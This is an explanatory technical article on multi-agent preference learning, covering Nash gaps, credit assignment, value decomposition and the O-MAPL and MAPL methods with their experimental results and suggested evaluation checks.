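Each robot earns 1 more by pushing in than by yielding, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to push in and earn 1 each, although both would earn 3 by yielding. When evaluators compare these two outcomes, each robot's label has an 88% probability of favouring the one where both yield. An algorithm that minimizes the Nash gap still does not select mutual yielding, because each robot could gain 1 by pushing in, which makes the gap 2.

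The best outcome to aim for depends on who controls the robots. If they belong to rival companies that can each retrain their own, mutual yielding probably won't last, and the Nash gap correctly reflects this weakness. The companies could still change the game, for instance by fining a robot that pushes in. With a fine of 2, pushing in would earn 2 against a robot that yields and −1 against one that pushes in, so yielding would be better in both cases.

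If one company controls both robots, it can make both yield. It can treat the joint policy as a single agent's policy and maximize the total reward, as Zhang and colleagues' practical method does. The data then need to cover only the best joint policy, as in the single-agent case, because neither robot can deviate on its own. But adding the rewards requires a common scale, which separate Bradley–Terry labels don't provide.

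## Building and testing a multi-agent preference learner

The algorithm with the coverage guarantee is too slow to run, so Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler pipeline. It starts from the same kind of data, with one label per agent, but trains the agents to maximize their total reward. It has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function for each agent that scores every step of a trajectory.
2. Train a *behaviour policy* by imitation, to estimate how likely the agents in the dataset were to take each action.
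3. Train a team on the learned rewards, with a penalty for actions that are unlikely under the behaviour policy.

### Which step, and which agent, earned the preference?

Each label compares whole trajectories, but training needs a reward at every step. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the sum of a trajectory's rewards, so a single label doesn't show how to divide that sum among the steps. For example, if a robot's total reward over five steps is 10, its trajectory has the same chance of being preferred whether the rewards are (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) or (2, 2, 2, 2, 2). Deciding which steps deserve the reward is the *credit-assignment problem*. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes existing offline methods for doing little to address this problem, even with one agent.

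Zhang and colleagues add a term that penalizes jumps in reward between adjacent steps. Apart from scaling, their loss is

$$\mathcal L(r) = -\,\mathbb E_D\sum_{i=1}^m \log P_{r_i}(y_i\mid\tau,\tau') \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb E_D\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\big(r_i(s_{h+1},\mathbf a_{h+1})-r_i(s_h,\mathbf a_h)\big)^2 .$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the $m$ agents. The second term smooths the rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the smoothing. This term equals $100\alpha$ for the rewards (10, 0, 0, 0, 0), which contain one jump of 10, and zero for five rewards of 2.

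Smoothing assumes that the reward changes gradually over time, which suits some tasks better than others. A robot that moves towards a target makes a little progress at every step, so a smooth reward is reasonable. In a warehouse, the true reward arrives all at once, when the robot delivers a parcel. Suppose that in every recorded episode the robot delivers each parcel it picks up. A reward for picking up then fits the labels as well as a reward for delivering, and a policy trained on it could repeatedly pick up and put down the same parcel. Smoothing would spread some of the reward over the drive between pickup and delivery, but the robot would still earn some reward for an unfinished delivery. The learner can correct this only if the data include episodes in which a robot picks up a parcel and fails to deliver it.

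Assigning credit among agents raises the same difficulty. If robot A always drives well when robot B yields, we can't tell from A's labels whether A's driving or B's yielding made the episode good. Trajectories in which only one agent changes its behaviour separate the two effects, so they help in learning the reward even when a Nash equilibrium is not the goal.

### A penalty for unusual actions

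Let $\mu(\mathbf a\mid s)$ be the probability of joint action $\mathbf a$ under the behaviour policy. The team trains on the reward

$$\sum_{i=1}^m r_i(s,\mathbf a) + \beta\log\mu(\mathbf a\mid s).$$

The penalty is $3.9\beta$ larger for an action with a probability of 1% than for one with a probability of 50%. It replaces the confidence bounds in the theory and is easier to compute, but it depends on how often an action occurs in the data, which is only loosely related to how well the comparisons determine the action's reward.

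The penalty is close to the KL term used for language models, which also includes a bonus of $\beta$ times the policy's entropy. In a one-step problem with exact rewards, the KL objective gives each action a probability proportional to $\mu e^{r/\beta}$. Without the entropy bonus, the policy puts all its probability on the action with the largest $\mu e^{r/\beta}$. As $\beta$ grows, this becomes the most common action in the data, regardless of the learned reward.

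For the final step, Zhang and colleagues use a *value-decomposition network* (VDN). A value function $Q$ estimates the total reward that will follow an action. A VDN gives each agent its own value function, based on what that agent observes, and represents the team's value as their sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf o,\mathbf a) = \sum_{i=1}^m Q_i(o_i,a_i).$$

The network trains on the team's total reward. Each agent can then choose its action alone, because the action that maximizes its own term also maximizes the sum. Ten agents with five actions each compare 50 values in total instead of almost ten million.

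A sum can't represent every kind of cooperation. Suppose a team of two robots gains 1 if both lift a crate, loses 1 if only one does, and gets 0 if neither does. If each robot independently lifts in 20% of a dataset, lifting has an average reward of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, compared with $-0.2$ for not lifting. The best-fitting sum therefore makes both robots choose not to lift, although lifting together is the best outcome.

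### What the data mixtures changed

Zhang and colleagues built datasets from different kinds of play. The expert data came from a well-trained team, and the unilateral data came from play in which one agent departed from that team's behaviour. The rest came from partly trained or random agents. A program generated the preferences from the true returns, without human labels.

The clearest results are from Overcooked, a game in which agents share a kitchen and have to cook and deliver dishes.

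| Dataset | Kinds of play | Mean return in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified | Expert, unilateral, partly trained, random | 238.9 |
| Mixed with unilateral | Expert, unilateral, random | 221.8 |
| Mixed without unilateral | Expert, random | 35.3 |
| Pure expert | Expert | 3.4 |

At the game's usual 20 points per dish, the first team delivered about twelve dishes and the last one almost none. Adding unilateral data to the expert and random data multiplied the return by about six. Adding data from the partly trained agents raised it only another 8%.

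This fits the theory, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of unilateral data, because the share of expert data falls as other kinds of play are added. The expert share matters because two expert trajectories have similar returns, so comparing them reveals little about what makes a trajectory good. If the program draws pairs at random, a quarter of the pairs compare two expert trajectories when half the trajectories are expert, and more than half do when three quarters are. A cleaner test would keep the expert share at one half and vary only how much of the other half is unilateral.

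The returns also don't test the theorem, which concerns the Nash gap and not a team's total reward. The failure with pure expert data probably comes from the reward and behaviour models. They were not trained on any kitchen in which something had gone wrong, so they are unreliable after the team's first mistake.

Diversity mattered less, or not at all, in two simpler games. In Spread, agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Tag, a group of agents chases faster ones. One possible reason is that even an expert starts Spread far from the landmarks and ends close to them, so a single expert trajectory contains both bad and good positions. Making a dish in Overcooked requires a long sequence of correct actions, and expert data contain no examples of that sequence going wrong.

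The pipeline also has trouble with larger teams. In a test with up to seven agents, random play beat the learned policy at the largest size.

### What the ablations can show

Zhang and colleagues tested the smoothing term by removing it. Performance fell in Reference, a game in which each agent has to tell its partner where to go, but not in Tag or Overcooked.

The Overcooked result is weak evidence about smoothing, because the full method used $\alpha = 0.001$ there, and removing a term that small was unlikely to change much. The value may be this small because the game's true reward comes in jumps. The evidence for smoothing comes mainly from one game, and anyone who uses the term should tune $\alpha$ for each task.

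The penalty for unusual actions has stronger support, since the Overcooked team earned nothing with $\beta = 0$. In Tag, the diversified data gave a return of 28.9 with $\beta = 10$, which penalises an action with 1% probability by 39 more than one with 50%. But depending on the scale of the learned reward, a penalty that large could make the policy do little more than copy common behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report no plain imitation baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from the preferences.

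### Learning values without a reward model

*O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) does include such a baseline. Its method, offline multi-agent preference learning, uses one label per team and assumes that all the agents share a reward. It learns the value function directly from preferences, without a reward model.

This is possible because a value function implies a reward. If $Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf a)$ is the value of an action and $V_{\text{tot}}(s')$ is the value of the state that follows, then

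$$r(s,\mathbf a) = Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E\,V_{\text{tot}}(s'),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If an action has a value of 5, the next state has a value of 4 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for the step must be 1.04. O-MAPL adds up these implied rewards along each trajectory and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then repeats three updates:

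1. Change each agent's $Q$ function and the rule for combining them, so that preferred trajectories get higher totals.
2. Change the state values so that they stay consistent with $Q$.
3. Train each agent to imitate its own actions in the data, with weight $e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}-V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an action whose value is 1 above the state's value gets a weight of 2.7, and one that is 1 below gets 0.37.

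The learner combines the agents' values in a weighted sum whose weights depend on the situation, whereas a VDN gives every agent a weight of 1. Bui and colleagues prove that the preference objective is concave in the agents' values and in the weights, which makes training more stable. The proof fails if the combining network has two or more layers.

O-MAPL has no smoothing term, but its objective includes $x - x^2/2$ for each implied reward $x$, which has a similar effect. This term stops the rewards from growing without limit and favours spreading credit over time. For a total reward of 10 over five steps, the terms add up to −40 if one step gets everything and to 0 if each step gets 2. Unlike a smoothing term, this sum is the same whether or not the large rewards are next to each other.

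The method assigns credit among agents less directly. In the third update, every agent's action at a given step gets the same weight, so an idle agent's action counts as much as that of the partner who did the work. The idle action loses weight only if the data also show the partner doing equally well with more help. Here too, the method needs trajectories in which only one agent's behavior changes.

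*Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (2026) assigns credit more explicitly, though its robots learn from rewards rather than preferences. It reveals the agents' actions one at a time, estimates the team's value after each, and credits each agent with the change. If the value goes from 5 to 7 after A's action and then to 6.5 after B's, A gets +2 and B gets −0.5. Training then keeps A's action and drops B's. But a fixed order can be unfair. In the crate example, if both robots lift, the first in the order gets −0.32 because its partner usually doesn't lift, and the second gets +1.6.

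### How much O-MAPL gains

Bui and colleagues knew of no human-labelled preference data for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they generated preference labels in two ways. In the first, they paired trajectories from datasets of known quality, such as "poor" and "good", and labelled the one from the better dataset as preferred. In the second, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, a description of both trajectories and asked it to choose between them.

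Most of the tests used 2,000 pairs per task and were run on StarCraft battles, in which each agent controls one unit. The table shows the published win rates averaged over all 19 battles.

| Method | Labels from dataset quality | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the preferred trajectories | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Preference learning separately for each agent | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 24.4% | 29.5% |
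| O-MAPL with a plain VDN sum | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |

The two-stage method does no better than imitating the preferred trajectories. Because it resembles the pipeline of Zhang and colleagues, this makes the missing baseline in their experiments more of a concern. Most of O-MAPL's gain comes from learning the values directly. Using learned weights instead of a plain sum adds less than three points, although with dataset labels the learned weights did better in 16 of the 19 battles and tied in one.

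GPT-4o's labels helped every method, including imitation. The dataset labels are crude, since they would rank an unlucky game by a good team above a lucky game by a poor one. But GPT-4o had information about how each game went.

Bui and colleagues also tested simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents, using 1,000 pairs per task and only the dataset labels. On Hopper, O-MAPL had a return of 1,114, compared with 890 for the two-stage method and 808 for imitation. On Ant, the three figures were 1,406, 1,334 and 1,304, with standard deviations above 120, so the differences may be noise. O-MAPL covers only cooperative tasks, and Bui and colleagues note that it still needs many preferences.

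### Training teams of language models

Language models increasingly work in teams, such as when one writes a program's main function and another writes a helper function. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) train pairs of small Qwen models for such work in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*. Their framework, MAPL, is a different method from O-MAPL.

The two agents first produce joint solutions to each task. An annotator compares two solutions and gives the whole team one label. After each round of training, the agents produce new solutions, and the annotator compares these with solutions from a *comparator*, which may be another model or an earlier version of the team. Unlike a fixed dataset, the new data show how the current team behaves.

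MAPL has two versions. MARLHF fits a reward model to the labels and then uses reinforcement learning. It samples four joint solutions to a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. MADPO applies DPO to the team. When the agents act separately, the probability of a joint solution is the product of their individual probabilities, so the team's score gap is a sum over agents:

$$g = \eta\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\pi_i(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi_i(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(l)}\right],$$

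where $w$ and $l$ are the winning and losing solutions and $\eta$ plays the part of $\beta$ in ordinary DPO. Both agents get an update with the same factor, $\sigma(-g)$. If one agent's changes alone bring the gap from 0 to 5, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.007, and the other agent nearly stops learning from that pair whether or not its own work has improved. A good helper function also loses probability whenever its partner's mistake makes the team lose.

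The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, writing short Python programs, calling software tools and planning trips. In the table, "separate" means that each agent sees only its own part of the task, and "shared" means that the policy sees everything. The comparator works the same way as the team unless the row lists a difference.

| Training | Summary score | Programs that pass | Correct tool calls | Valid trip plans |
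|---|---|---|---|---|
| One larger model, untrained | 30.3 | 56.3% | 47.5% | 71.3% |
| One larger model, ordinary RLHF | 79.4 | 65.0% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| Two agents, untrained | 22.9 | 50.0% | 12.8% | 66.2% |
| Two agents, true reward (MAGRPO) | 93.5 | 71.3% | 43.8% | 76.2% |
| MARLHF, separate | 86.3 | 61.0% | 22.7% | 70.5% |
| MARLHF, shared | 92.0 | 64.4% | 38.5% | 76.4% |
| MADPO, separate | 92.9 | 58.8% | 15.6% | 41.5% |
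| MADPO, shared | 87.4 | 65.8% | 48.3% | 73.6% |
| MARLHF, separate with a shared comparator | 56.4 | 20.3% | 14.9% | 62.4% |

MARLHF improved on untrained pairs in all four tasks, and the best versions of MAPL did nearly as well as training on the true reward in summaries and trip plans. The evidence for using a team at all is weaker. The best team beat the best single model of similar size by 0.8 percentage points on both programs and trips, each time using a policy with access to all the information. With separate agents, MADPO produced much worse trip plans than no training.

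When separate agents learned from comparisons with a comparator that saw the whole task, their program pass rate fell from 61.0% to 20.3%. Liu and colleagues explain that the agents can't reproduce behaviour that depends on information they don't have. Larger comparators often hurt performance too, and one four times the size of each agent lowered MARLHF's summary score from 86.3 to 66.5. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gap in ability. The labels may also have become less useful, since a comparator that almost always wins reveals little about which of the team's own solutions are better.

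Collecting data during training helped more clearly. With 80 pairs in total, MADPO's program pass rate rose from 23.0% when all the pairs were collected before training to 58.5% when they were collected in four rounds. Trip planning was an exception, where MADPO scored 46.8% with the fixed data and 43.2% with the data collected in rounds.

The choice of reinforcement learning method mattered even more. CoLLM-CC, which trains a second network to predict future reward, was the best method on programs when it had the true reward, with a 75.2% pass rate, but it reached only 46.5% with a learned reward. MAGRPO, which only compares solutions within a group, fell less, from 71.3% to 61.0%. A method's results with a known reward are therefore a poor guide to its results with preferences.

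All these labels came from exact reward functions. After each round, MAPL also kept the pairs whose winning solutions had the highest true returns, which can't be known from a person's choices alone. A project with human labels would need another way to choose which pairs to keep, such as an absolute rating of each winner.

### The three designs compared

| | Zhang and colleagues | Bui and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
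|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | One per agent | One per team | One per team |
| Source of labels | True returns | Dataset quality or GPT-4o | True reward functions |
| Data | Fixed | Fixed | New pairs during training |
| Separate reward model | Yes | No | In MARLHF only |
| Credit over time | Smoothing | Limit on each step's reward | No special term |
| Plain imitation baseline | No | Yes | No |

The returns and win rates come from different tasks, so they can't show which design is best. None of the three designs has been tested with human evaluators, who would report ties, get tired and disagree about which agent deserves credit. Nika and colleagues keep the one-label-per-agent format and allow a fraction of the labels to be corrupted, but their contribution is theoretical.

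### Checks for a trained team

A reward model can distinguish good teams from bad ones without identifying what made them good, and a high average return can hide this problem. Three checks test for it. They need some fresh labels or a trusted measure of success, because evaluating with the learned reward would repeat its mistakes.

A reward model's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on comparisons in which only one agent's behaviour differs, so it helps to set some of these aside before training and report accuracy on them separately. A model might get 90% of all pairs right but only 55% of these, and on 200 such pairs, 55% is within one and a half standard errors of guessing. Once the agents are trained, another test is to keep all but one fixed and train that one further against the trusted measure. If its own reward rises, the team wasn't at an equilibrium. If it doesn't, that is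 weaker evidence that the team was at one, since the extra training may have missed the best deviation.

One way to inspect each agent's learned reward is to plot it step by step next to events such as pickups, deliveries and collisions. A reward that peaks at the pickup and stays flat at the delivery predicts the failure described earlier. Another test is to replace one agent's actions with waiting and leave the others' unchanged. If the agent had been doing useful work, the learned reward should fall. A similar test works for language models. In the programming task, the main function made valid use of the helper in only 40.2% of cases with separate MARLHF agents, so many of the programs that passed may have been one agent's work. Replacing the helper with an empty function would show how many.

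**Testing with unfamiliar partners.** Agents that train together can settle on private conventions, such as always passing on the left, that fail with other partners. Training five two-agent teams from different random starts and then swapping partners between teams gives 20 mixed pairs to compare with the five original ones. If the original pairs deliver twelve dishes and the mixed pairs deliver two, the agents have learned each other's habits more than the task. A system that will work with people also needs trials with people, including some who make mistakes, because expert data leave out partners who depart from the plan.
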